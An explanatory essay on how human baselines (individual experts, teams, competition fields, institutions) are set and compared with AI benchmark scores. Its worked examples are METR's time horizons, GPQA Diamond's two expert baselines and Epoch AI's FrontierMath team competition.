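# Individual experts, teams and competition fields as the human reference for AI performance

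## What can an AI system's performance be compared with?

A human baseline is the human performance on a task that researchers compare an AI system's performance with. A score of 60% on a set of mathematics problems means little unless readers know whether trained mathematicians score 40% or 90% on the same problems. Claims that a system is "human-level" or "superhuman" are comparisons with a human baseline, so they depend on whether that baseline comes from one person, a team, everyone who entered a competition, or an organisation with years to work on the task.

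Whether an AI model outperforms humans can depend on which human reference is used. In 2025 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, gave an AI model and teams of mathematics students and specialists the same problems from its FrontierMath test. The model beat the average team but lost to all the teams combined, when a problem counted as solved if any team had solved it. Epoch AI thought the fair human figure lay somewhere between the average and combined scores, which makes the contest roughly a draw.

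The term "human performance" has long been ambiguous. *Recent Advances in Natural Language Inference* (2019), a survey of language tests, found that it could mean the average of several judges, the majority vote of those judges, or the score of the researchers who had built the test. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) ask "compared to which humans?" about superintelligence, but leave the detailed discussion out of scope.

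### Basic terms

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method, so that different AI systems and people can take the same test. A leaderboard ranks entrants by score, and a rank can be converted into a percentile. An entrant at the 90th percentile did better than 90% of the group. The skill this represents depends on who is in the group. A chess player at the 90th percentile of randomly chosen adults is much weaker than one at the 90th percentile of a championship field.

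Much of the human data comes from two kinds of competition. Kaggle hosts machine-learning competitions in which entrants build models that make predictions from a dataset, and the best places on the leaderboard earn bronze, silver and gold medals. *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) graded AI systems against the leaderboards of past Kaggle competitions. In a capture the flag (CTF) competition, entrants hack into prepared systems to find a secret string, the flag. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) built a benchmark from CTF challenges and rated their difficulty by first-solve time, the time the fastest team took.

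The AI competitor is usually an agent. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an agent as an AI that can plan towards goals, carry out multi-step tasks and interact with its environment, with little or no human oversight. In the agent that Zhang and colleagues built, for example, the model reads its memory of the task so far and proposes a command, a computer runs the command, and the output goes into the memory for the next step. The loop ends when the agent submits an answer or runs out of steps. The software that runs such a loop is called a scaffold, and the score measures the model and scaffold together.

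An agent may succeed on one run and fail on the next, which is why evaluators report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts by the same system succeeds. Chan and colleagues estimate it by running the system n times on a task, counting the c successes, and asking how often a random choice of k runs would contain no success at all:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to pick b items out of a. If two out of ten runs on a task succeed, pass@1 is 20%. Of the 252 ways to choose five of those runs, 56 contain only failures, so pass@5 is about 78%. The score is higher because the system gets more attempts, not because it is better at the task. The benchmark score is the average over all tasks.

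### From one person to an institution

The smallest reference is a typical person. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) by the abilities of "a well-educated adult", and Genewein and colleagues put AGI at roughly the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. Scoring a system against a typical person requires a rule for choosing whom to test. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, who work under the same instructions and with the same tools as the system. The system's score is the percentage of those people it outperforms. The paper also proposes a separate score for each of ten faculties, such as memory and reasoning, because AI systems are uneven. For example, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare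 and colleagues, 2026) describes leading systems that answer expert-level science questions but still struggle to count the objects in a picture. A system that beats the typical person does better than about half of adults at the task, which is informative for everyday tasks but a very low bar for specialist tasks on which most adults would score nothing.

The usual next comparison is with a typical expert. Researchers set an individual-expert baseline by giving the task to qualified people who each work on it alone. If the system beats the group's median, a client has a better than even chance of getting a better result on that task from the system than from one of these experts hired at random. The baseline depends heavily on who counts as qualified, since a doctoral student and a specialist with thirty years' experience may both meet the definition.

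The next reference is the best individual, as in the famous chess and Go matches. A system that beats this reference does the task better than anyone working alone. This is a strong claim and hard to establish, because it requires finding the right person. Burnell and colleagues considered asking whether a system matches the highest scorer in their sample, and noted that the uncertainty around a maximum is difficult to quantify. Adding people to the sample can raise the maximum but not lower it. The "Levels of AGI", a scale that Google DeepMind presented in 2023, also compares systems with progressively better individuals. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces a version whose levels run through the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of skilled adults to "superhuman", which means outperforming 100% of humans, each taken individually.

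A team baseline comes from people who worked on the task together. If a system beats it, a handful of people could not match the system by pooling what they knew and checking each other's work, at least in the time they had.

Competitions offer three further references, all drawn from the competition field, meaning every individual and team that entered.

1. A field rank is the place an AI result took, or would have taken, on the leaderboard. A high rank means that the system did better than most of those who entered, and they may include weekend hobbyists as well as professionals.
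2. The best entry is the winner's result. A system that beats it has beaten everyone who turned up, which is the same as beating everyone who could have turned up only if the competition attracted the strongest people in the world.
3. The union score is the share of problems that at least one entrant solved. Epoch AI's combined tally was a union score. No entrant achieved it, so a system that beats it has solved more than all the separate solvers managed between them, including problems that only one of them could do.

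The largest reference is an institution, meaning a lasting organisation such as a laboratory or ministry, or a whole discipline, with division of labour, money, records and authority. To outperform one, an AI system must do alone what the institution does over years. Genewein and colleagues set their bar for artificial superintelligence (ASI) at roughly this level. They require a system to reliably outperform hypothetical groups of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years, and to do so across virtually all domains of human activity, perhaps ten times faster. They compare the size of such a group to that of an entire specialised research field or a large corporation.

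Individual experts, teams and competition fields are ordered here by scale, which only loosely matches how hard they are to beat. A badly run team can do worse than its best member, and the winner of a small local contest may be weaker than a typical professional.

### Time, tools, incentives and attempts

When an AI system is compared with a team or a competition field instead of a single expert, the time allowed, the tools, the incentives and the number of attempts tend to change too. Any of these can change a score even if nobody's ability does.

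OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reported gold-medal scores for their models on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, used the contest as an example in a post that Zvi Mowshowitz's *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) quotes at length. Tao imagined a team leader who changes the exam by giving students days for each question, letting them use textbooks and the internet, letting them work together, or submitting only the best of six solutions. Students who might miss a bronze medal under the normal rules might reliably reach gold under some of these changes.

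Time is hard to match because an AI system and a person can do very different amounts of work in the same number of hours. Tao compared a well-resourced AI run to giving students a machine that lets them experience months of work during a session of four and a half hours. An evaluator can match the two sides on hours, money or amount of work, but rarely on all three at once.

An AI system may have tools that did not exist when the humans it is compared with competed. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that their agents often had more recent technology than the Kaggle entrants they were ranked against. Genewein and colleagues limit their hypothetical experts to the technology of 2010, because better technology makes people more capable. In the extreme case, a group of experts could build a superintelligence first and let it do the task.

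People paid a flat fee may not try as hard as people competing for a prize, so Epoch AI paid prizes to its winning teams. An AI system doesn't need a prize, but its developer has an interest in which results the public sees. Tao illustrates this with one of his altered exams, in which the leader withdraws the team if no student finds a satisfactory solution, and nobody hears that it took part. He declined to comment on any self-reported result if the company had not disclosed its method before the competition.

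The number of attempts allowed has caused the most argument. Emily Riehl, a mathematician at Johns Hopkins University, objected in Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed* that the models often generate several solutions and pick the strongest, as if several students had worked separately and handed in only their best paper. Mowshowitz, in his response to Tao, had already defended running many copies of a model in parallel, which he considers fair because AI systems can do the same in real use. He seems right, provided the system itself picks the answer. But a pass@k score counts a problem as solved if any of k attempts is correct, even if the system had no idea which one, and a union score gives a group of humans the same advantage. The gap between producing a correct answer and identifying it is small in a CTF, where the flag confirms success,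 but it can be very large for a proof or a medical diagnosis.

Mowshowitz also argues that the conditions matter less than Tao suggests, since almost all high-school students would still score zero with nearly every one of these advantages. That is persuasive if the model is being compared with a typical student, but it doesn't help show whether the model matches the best contestants, for whom a single problem can determine which medal they win.

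An invented example shows that the error can favor either the AI or the humans. Suppose that a system breaks four out of ten ciphers in a typical run. One tester gives a professional cryptographer an hour with pen and paper, and she breaks five. The tester then runs the system eight times with a full set of software, counts every cipher that any run broke, and reports that AI beats the expert, seven to five. A second tester gives the ciphers to a club of forty hobbyists, who have a weekend, their own software and a cash prize. The average member breaks three, but between them the members break nine. The system gets one run and breaks four, so the second tester reports that humans beat AI, nine to four, even though the system did better than the average member. Both testers counted correctly, but neither compared one run with one person on equal terms, or eight runs with eight people.

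Showing that a comparison was unfair does not show that the humans were better. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) examined tests of language understanding and found flaws that favoured the systems or made the comparison unfair. It concluded that there was no real evidence of superhuman performance at the time, and no basis for claiming the opposite. The minimum remedy is to disclose how the comparison was made. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, calls for developers to state how many people took the test, how they were qualified and recruited, and where their conditions differed from the AI system's.

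### Individuals and institutions

A study that could show a system beats individuals is fairly easy to imagine but laborious to run. It would give the system and a good sample of people the same tasks under matched conditions, and would take each participant perhaps a day. Most benchmarks with a human baseline attempt this kind of comparison.

Institutions such as research disciplines work on a different scale from exam contestants, so even a high exam score does not measure what they do. The mathematician Daniel Litt observed in 2025 that olympiad contestants have about an hour and a half for each problem, while high-quality research takes months or years. Riehl quotes Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who says that when he arrived at Cambridge as an undergraduate with an olympiad gold medal, he was in no position to help any of the research mathematicians there. This does not mean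 that AI cannot do research. Genewein and colleagues already cite a single batch of AI runs that generated hundreds of mathematical manuscripts, many of them with computer-checked proofs.

Proof that AI outperforms individuals can leave entirely open whether it outperforms institutions. No one can hire ten thousand experts for ten years as a control group, so evidence that AI could outperform an institution has to come from the kind of work institutions do, over the periods in which they do it, and from what is known about how much an organisation adds to or takes away from its members' abilities.

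## What does a baseline set by individual experts measure?

Researchers who set an individual-expert baseline have to decide whom to hire, how to pay them, how long to let them work, and what to do about the people who fail. Any of these decisions can shift the baseline, sometimes by more than the gap between one AI model and its successor.

METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), an organisation that tests what AI agents can do on their own, has documented its baselines unusually well. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, a METR study, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and timed skilled people on most of them. They used the human times as a scale of difficulty for AI.

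### Hiring, paying and timing the experts

The tasks came from three sets. HCAST supplied 97 tasks that take people between one minute and 30 hours, ranging from looking up a fact on Wikipedia to fixing a subtle bug in a large software library. RE-Bench supplied seven machine-learning research tasks of eight hours each. The third set consists of 66 single-step tasks that take seconds, such as picking which of four files most likely contains a password.

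For HCAST, METR hired contractors with an average of about five years' relevant experience, most of whom had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They worked in the same computer environment as the AI agents. METR recorded their screens and audio to prevent cheating, and discarded attempts in which they used forbidden AI tools. It paid them for up to eight hours per task, with bonuses for succeeding and for finishing faster than other contractors. A program scored each attempt, and the contractors and AI agents had to reach the same target score to succeed.

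Kwa and colleagues count 286 successes, but they give the number of attempts as 558 in one passage and about 460 in another, so the success rate was between 51% and 62%. Failures do not count towards a task's length, because collecting enough attempts to estimate how human success changes with time would have been impractical, and because many people seemed to fail for reasons that don't apply to a model. Some lacked the right expertise, and others may have got bored. The pay scheme also gave contractors a reason to guess quickly or give up on a hard task, since they could earn more on an easier one.

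Dropping failed attempts makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. If three people try a task, and one finishes in two hours while the others give up after six, METR would rate it as a two-hour task. The distortion is worst for long tasks, where often fewer than half of the attempts succeeded. It also understates AI performance, because a model that solves the task gets credit for only two hours of human work.

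If several people succeed at a task, METR takes the geometric mean of their times, which is the nth root of the product of n times. Times of one hour and four hours give two hours, whereas the ordinary average is two and a half. The geometric mean gives a single very slow person less influence, and Kwa and colleagues found that it predicts model performance better. For 21 tasks, they had no human times and used a researcher's estimate.

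### From human times to a time horizon

Each AI model then attempts each task about eight times. METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time:

P(success) = σ(β × (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here t is the human time for the task, and METR estimates h and β separately for each model. If t equals h, the expression in brackets is zero and the predicted chance is one half, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. The slope β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. For example, a model with h = 2 hours and β = 1 has a predicted success rate of 80% on half-hour tasks, 50% on two-hour tasks and 20% on eight-hour tasks. Its 80% time horizon is therefore half an hour. The fit gives less weight to tasks that closely resemble one another, so a family of twenty similar puzzles can't dominate the result.

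METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* cautions against two misreadings of "time horizon". A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take human experts, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent's chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

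Kwa and colleagues used a similar calculation to estimate a time horizon for people. Based on their contractors' successes and failures, the 50% horizon was about 1.5 hours, even though METR was willing to pay for eight. OpenAI's o3, with a horizon of about 110 minutes, would have passed that in 2025. Kwa and colleagues warn against comparing the two directly, because they think the pay scheme made the human figure artificially low. The essay *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* argues that this imperfect human record is still a better guide to human-level ability than a fixed success rate at every task length, and suggests that AI will reach human-level horizons in roughly 2026 or 2027. The essay has a point, since it is odd to demand a 50% success rate from a model on tasks at which most paid professionals failed. But 1.5 hours is a very low bar, because people who guess in order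 to get to the next job don't show what professionals can do.

### The latest values

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged the suite to 228 tasks and gave 50% horizons of 3.5 minutes for the first GPT-4, 214 minutes for GPT-5 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. The confidence interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 170 to 729 minutes. In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in the fitting, which lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. The corrected horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 was 11 hours and 59 minutes. In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and noted that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

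The human data are weakest at the task lengths the best models have now reached. In January 2026, only 5 of the 31 tasks rated at eight hours or more had measured human times, and METR used estimates for the other 26. In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), METR calculates that 80% of individual human times fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of estimates within a factor of four. A task estimated at eight hours could therefore really take a person two.

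These errors do not fully cancel out, because the tasks with the longest ratings are disproportionately ones whose length METR has overestimated. This inflates the measured horizons of the models that solve them. One attempt to correct for the noise reduced the horizon of Opus 4.6 from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 38 minutes, although METR could not rule out any reduction between zero and 60%. Leaving out publicly available tasks had a similar effect, giving 7 hours 11 minutes. Opus 4.6 seems to have had about an even chance of completing METR's day-long tasks, but the data are too uncertain to show whether "day-long" means seven hours or twelve.

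The time a task takes people is also an uneven measure of how hard it is for AI. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) notes that AI systems fail at some simple spatial tasks but quickly complete other tasks that would take people an extremely long time. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) re-analysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks, but that difficulty rises at a nearly steady rate outside that range. A model's horizon therefore grows from 3 minutes to 30 minutes much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although each is a tenfold increase.

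### A newcomer's time and an insider's time

METR's contractors are experts in their field but unfamiliar with the project they are working on. Kwa and colleagues compared outside contractors with the maintainers of METR's own code on a few real issues from that code, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times longer. One fix took a maintainer five minutes and a contractor 81 minutes. Another took a maintainer 20 minutes, while a contractor spent 113 minutes on a solution that still needed changes before METR could use it.

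The AI models they tested did about as well as the contractors' times would predict, but worse than the maintainers' times would. The easiest issue for the maintainers, writing simple comments in ten files, took them less than five minutes, but no model completed it in 30 runs. The models had knowledge of the tools that some contractors lacked, but had difficulty with the wider context of the codebase.

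So a twelve-hour horizon means twelve hours of work for a competent newcomer. METR recommends thinking of a new hire or freelance contractor instead of someone who already knows the project. The factor of 5 to 18 comes from a handful of issues and probably overstates the difference on METR's main tasks, which are designed to need little background knowledge. But it does apply to much ordinary professional work, where knowing the codebase, the client or the case history is a large part of what an employer pays for.

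### RE-Bench and a fixed working day

For most of its tasks, METR fixes the score and measures the time people take to reach it. In RE-Bench, which METR published in 2024, it limits the time and compares scores instead. The tasks are small research projects, such as repairing a damaged language model or predicting the best design for a large training run from much smaller ones. Contractors from the same pool had eight hours per task and were told to get the highest score they could.

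Kwa and colleagues set the pass mark at the average score of the expert contractors who had worked for between seven and nine hours. An AI run that reaches this average counts as a success, so passing means matching what a typical expert achieved in a working day. The best experts may have scored far higher. The experts could use AI tools, so the pass mark may be higher than if they had worked unaided.

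Among earlier models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the pass mark in 4% of runs and o3 in 40%. By March 2026 METR's suite included five of the RE-Bench tasks, and Opus 4.5 still failed at least half of its runs on four of them. Opus 4.6 passed every run on three of those four and 86% of runs on the other. These results account for nearly all of the improvement on public tasks between the two models. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that Opus 4.6 had memorised them. METR noted that Opus 4.6 is particularly good at problems where the aim is to get the highest possible score. RE-Bench consists of such problems, and it no longer distinguishes the strongest models from a typical expert given a day.

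### Two expert scores on the same test

GPQA Diamond shows that a baseline can change even when the test stays the same. GPQA has 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, each with four options. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), people who had or were studying for a doctorate in the relevant field answered 65% of them correctly. Skilled people from other fields answered 34% correctly, despite having full access to the web and spending more than half an hour per question on average. Diamond is a subset of 198 of these questions that AI developers use as a standard test.

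The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, a research group that collected published human scores, lists two expert baselines for Diamond. The experts in the original GPQA study scored 81.2%, and experts that OpenAI recruited later scored 69.7%.

The difference mattered in September 2024, when OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* announced that its o1 model exceeded "human PhD-level accuracy" on GPQA. With one answer per question, o1 scored 77.3% on Diamond. That is about eight points above the score of OpenAI's own experts and four points below that of the original GPQA experts, so the claim held only against OpenAI's group.

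The gap is more likely to come from how questions were selected for Diamond than from the experts' credentials. The GPQA team chose questions partly because the expert validators had answered them correctly and most non-experts had not. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* describes the rule as requiring both experts to be right, but a strict version would have produced an expert score of 100%, so there must have been exceptions. Credentials would favor OpenAI's group, whose experts had doctorates, while some of the original experts were still studying for theirs.

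Selecting questions this way raises the scores of the experts whose answers determined the selection. This explains why the experts scored 65% on the full set but 81% on Diamond, a subset with a reputation for being harder. The selection also explains why the non-experts scored 21.9% on Diamond, below the 25% expected from random guessing. A new group of experts gets no such advantage, so 70% is probably the better estimate of how a newly hired scientist would do. That estimate would be more convincing if OpenAI had stated in its announcement how many experts took part, how long they had or what they could look up.

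Later writers have confused the two baselines. *FrontierScience*, which introduces a newer science benchmark, gives the expert baseline as 70% but credits it to the original GPQA study. It also reports that GPT-5.2 scored 92% on GPQA, well above both baselines. Leading models therefore beat the experts whichever baseline is used, though the choice still affects when they first did so.

### How good are published baselines?

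Undocumented baselines are common. *Position* (Wei, Paskov and colleagues, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2025) presents a checklist for designing, running and reporting human baselines and uses it to review 115 of them. It concludes that existing methods are neither rigorous nor well documented enough to reliably measure differences between human and AI performance.

The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's list of human baselines includes scores obtained in very different ways. On MATH, a set of competition problems, a doctoral student in computer science scored 40% and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad scored 90%. The 89.8% expert score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, is an estimate by its creators. The human score of 100% on VPCT, a visual test, comes from three volunteers. Each number can appear on a chart as a horizontal line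 labelled "human", with nothing to show whether it comes from one person, three volunteers or an estimate.

Better reporting would help readers discount such lines. *BetterBench* (2024), a scheme for grading benchmarks, gives full marks for human performance only if the benchmark's developers explain how they obtained the figure. *STREAM (ChemBio)* says a developer should also justify its choice of human statistic if it is neither the mean nor the same measure as the AI score, which would expose a comparison between, say, an average person and a model's best run.

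A baseline can be reported openly and still be unsound, as METR's shows. Somewhere between 38% and 49% of the attempts failed, and most of the long tasks have no measured time. But METR published these facts, so critics can recalculate its results under different assumptions. OpenAI's announcement alone doesn't give enough detail to do the same for its GPQA experts.

### Work for one person

A good individual-expert baseline shows whether a client could give a task to the AI system instead of hiring someone. This can be useful to know even when the system often fails. Kwa and colleagues priced expert labour at about $144 an hour and found that more than 80% of the successful AI runs cost less than a tenth of what a person would have. A client would also have to pay for the failed runs and for someone to check the work. On issues from METR's own code, checking took its maintainers about three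 and a half minutes per run.

This answer applies to tasks with clear instructions and automatic scoring. Kwa and colleagues rated their HCAST and RE-Bench tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as a changing environment or a limited resource. The tasks averaged 3.2 out of 16 and none scored above 8, whereas they estimated that "write a good research paper" would score between 9 and 15. On HCAST, each additional point was associated with an AI success rate about eight percentage points lower than the task's length would predict. Performance improved at a similar rate on messier and tidier tasks, so messiness seems more likely to delay AI success than to prevent it permanently, though METR has not tested anything as messy as ordinary research.

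Making the tasks longer would not turn this into a test against an organisation. None of METR's tasks involves working with other people or agents. METR also requires that a task cannot be trivially split into independent pieces, so it counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. The rule makes sense for measuring how long an agent can sustain a single line of work, but organisations exist in large part to divide work among many people, and the rule excludes the simplest way of doing that.

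A baseline set by individuals can only cover tasks that one person can complete, and METR checked for this before using a task. A project that needs a chemist, a lawyer and a factory manager would never enter the suite, because every contractor who attempted it alone would fail. Kwa and colleagues extrapolate towards a horizon of one month, which they define as 167 working hours. An AI system that reached it could do, about half the time, what one skilled newcomer does in a month. Whether it could do what a hundred people working together do in that month would depend on how they divide the work and how much they lose in coordinating it. METR's baselines provide no data on either, because each contractor worked alone.

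## How much does the bar rise from one person to many?

The simplest way to build a larger reference from people like METR's contractors is to have them work separately, then combine their results. Even though they don't share ideas or check each other's work, the bar can rise a long way, depending on how the evaluator combines the results.

Suppose three people answer the same five true-or-false questions. Ana gets questions 1, 2 and 3 right, Ben gets 1 and 2, and Carla gets 1 and 4. Their average score is 47%, and the best of them, Ana, scores 60%. Their union score, the share of questions that at least one of them gets right, is 80% (questions 1 to 4). But if they vote on every question, the majority is right only on questions 1 and 2, so the group scores 40%, below the members' average.

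Taking the best assumes that someone knows who the best person is, and taking the union assumes that someone knows which answer is right. A vote requires neither, so the group could submit its answer without outside help. Voting also amplifies the members' tendency to be right or wrong. If five people answer independently and each is right 70% of the time, their majority is right 84% of the time, but if each is right only 30% of the time, the majority is right 16% of the time.

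Numerical estimates can be averaged instead of put to a vote. If people's errors are independent, they partly cancel out, and the typical error shrinks with the square root of the number of people, so the average of a hundred estimates is about ten times as accurate as a single one. Averaging does not reduce an error that everyone shares.

### The best of n people

Suppose that scores on a test follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, and that n people take the test. *Order statistics for normal distributions* gives the formula for the score to expect from the best of them, in standard deviations above the mean:

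E(n) = n ∫ x Φ(x)^(n − 1) φ(x) dx

Here φ(x) is the height of the bell curve at score x, and Φ(x) is the share of people who score below x. Someone with score x comes first only if the other n − 1 people all score lower, which has probability Φ(x)^(n − 1). We multiply by n because any of the n people could come first.

The integral has no simple solution, but a computer can evaluate it. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* lists exact values for groups of up to 200. For larger groups, *Accurate Approximation to the Extreme Order Statistics of Gaussian Samples* (Chen and Tyler, 1999) gives an approximate formula that fits in a spreadsheet cell, Φ⁻¹(0.5264^(1/n)). It is within about 0.02 of the exact value for the two largest groups here. The last column converts the results to scores on an invented test with a mean of 50 points and a standard deviation of 10.

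| Number of people | Expected best, in standard deviations above the mean | Expected best on the invented test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 65 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 75 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 82 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 89 |

Going from one person to ten raises the bar by 15 points, but going from 1,000 to 10,000 raises it by only about six. Growth is slow because the bell curve thins out at an increasing rate, in proportion to e^(−x²/2) at x standard deviations from the mean, so each further step up requires a much larger group to contain even one person that good. The expected best of n people is at most √(2 ln n) standard deviations above the mean, and a group of ten would have to grow to 10,000 to double that limit. Even the best of ten billion people, more than are alive today, would be only about 6.4 standard deviations above the mean.

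Even if two groups have the same distribution of ability, the larger one is expected to contain the stronger top player. *gaussian order statistics* (2023) describes how a researcher named Bilalic applied this reasoning to chess, where far more men than women compete. He calculated how much of the gap between the top men and the top women would result from the difference in group size alone.

However, real competition fields are not random draws from a bell curve. When a contest narrows 10,000 entrants to ten finalists, the best finalist is close to the best of all 10,000, not the best of ten random entrants. Entrants also learn from the same courses and copy the same methods, so their scores are correlated. If every pair of scores has a correlation of 0.5, the expected best of 100 falls from 2.5 standard deviations above the mean to 1.8.

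Luck also raises the winning score. If half the variation in scores is luck, the winner among 100 people scores 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, but would on average score only about 1.25 above it on a second test. Luck similarly inflates the score of an AI developer who reports the best of 100 runs.

### The union of separate attempts

A union score can rise much faster than the best individual score. If solver i has probability p_i of solving a problem, and the solvers succeed or fail independently, then:

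P(at least one succeeds) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p_n) = 1 − Π(1 − p_i)

Each bracket is the chance that one solver fails, and their product is the chance that everyone fails. If ten solvers each have a 20% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 89%. The measure is useless where guessing works, because two people who give opposite answers to every true-or-false question have a union score of 100%. It makes more sense for FrontierMath, whose answers are typically large integers or complicated expressions that are very hard to guess.

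The FrontierMath competition that Epoch AI held at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2025 shows how inaccurate the formula can be. About forty people competed in eight teams of four or five. They were exceptional mathematics undergraduates and subject specialists, such as doctoral students and people with graduate degrees. The teams had 4.5 hours for 23 problems and could search the internet and write code, but could not use generative AI or ask anyone outside the team. Seven were general problems that a talented undergraduate could attempt, and sixteen were advanced problems in topology, algebraic geometry, combinatorics and number theory.

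The teams generally solved between three and six problems and averaged 19%. Between them, they solved eight different problems, or 35%. OpenAI's o4-mini-medium solved five, or 22%, and at least one team had also solved each of those five.

If the teams' successes had been independent, eight teams averaging 19% would together have solved about 81% of the problems (1 − 0.81⁸), or nearly 19 of the 23. They solved only eight, with about 35 correct answers between them, so on average more than four teams solved each of those eight. The most likely reason is that the problems varied greatly in difficulty. If eight problems were within reach in an afternoon and the other fifteen were not, each team would have had a roughly even chance on each of the eight and almost none on the rest, and more teams of the same kind would have added little.

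### Eight teams against one run

Epoch AI saw a problem with each of the two human scores. No team had specialists in all four advanced subjects, so the average understates what a fully staffed team could do. The union, which Epoch AI compared to pass@8, gives people up to eight tries at each problem, while the model had one. Epoch AI estimated a fair human score on these problems at around 20–30%.

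The union is the highest score that any method of choosing between the teams' answers could reach, so the objection to it is right in principle, but the overlap between teams weakens it here. If four or five teams independently reached the same long number while the others' wrong answers were scattered, choosing the most common answer would have found the right one. A vote would have missed any problem that only one team solved, but it might still have come fairly close to 35%.

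Epoch AI's headline estimate for people was higher, at 30–50%, because Epoch tried to adjust the competition results to reflect the full benchmark. FrontierMath then had three difficulty tiers, and the hardest made up 70% of the competition problems but 40% of the full set. Weighting each tier by its share of the full benchmark raised the team average to about 30% and the union to 52%.

The same weighting gives o4-mini-medium about 37%, but the model scored 19% on the full benchmark. Epoch AI therefore doubted the method, and suggested that the easier competition problems may have been unusually easy for their tier. The sample was also tiny, with only three problems from the second tier. That tier counts for 40% of the weighted score, so each of its problems moves the result by 13 percentage points, compared with 2.5 for a problem from the hardest tier.

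If the weighting inflates human scores as much as the model's, the human range on the full benchmark would be closer to 15–27% than 30–52%. The model falls between the average team and the union when both sides are weighted or both are unweighted. Comparing the weighted human range with the model's unweighted 19% would wrongly suggest that people were far ahead.

A fairer test of the union would also give the model several attempts. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) reports 32 runs of GPT-5 on 290 problems. GPT-5 solved 29% of the problems on one run, 43% within eight runs and 46% within 32. Epoch AI then ran it another 100 times on each of ten unsolved problems, and it solved none of them. ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI system that could also search the web, solved 27% on one run and 45% within eight.

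In other fields too, a model's repeated runs solve many of the same tasks. SRE-Bench tests whether a model can work out what a program does without seeing its source code. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of the benchmark's tasks in one attempt and 68.7% within four.

| Solver | One attempt | Several attempts, counting any success | The same number of attempts if independent |
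|---|---|---|---|
| Human teams, FrontierMath competition | 19% | 35% (8 teams) | 81% |
| GPT-5, FrontierMath | 29% | 43% (8 runs) | 94% |
| ChatGPT Agent, FrontierMath | 27% | 45% (8 runs) | 92% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, SRE-Bench | 55.9% | 68.7% (4 runs) | 96% |

The rows cover different tasks, so they don't show whether the people or the models were better. But eight attempts raised the score by 16 points for the human teams and by 14 and 18 points for the two AI systems on FrontierMath. Comparing one side's combined score with the other side's single attempt can therefore easily produce a difference as large as the one a tester is trying to measure.

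Adding a different kind of solver helps more than repeating the same one. Across all of Epoch AI's FrontierMath runs, 57% of the problems were solved at least once. GPT-5's 32 runs solved one problem that no other model had solved, while ChatGPT Agent's 16 runs solved 14. ChatGPT Agent's web search probably explains the difference, since some problems rely on obscure results that a solver can look up and adapt. By the same logic, a human group would probably gain more from one specialist in a subject it lacks than from several more people with the same training.

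### Where AI stands on FrontierMath now

Newer models have passed most of these figures in ordinary scored runs. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro scored 50% on the three original tiers, close to the top of the weighted human range. OpenAI funded the benchmark and has access to all of those problems and most of their solutions. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 52% on the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% on the others, a difference Epoch AI did not find statistically significant.

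In June 2026 Epoch AI released a new version of the benchmark that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists 123 corrected and five deleted problems in the original tiers. The human teams worked on the old version, where a correct answer from them or the model could have been marked wrong because of a faulty answer key, so their scores are not strictly comparable with results on the new version.

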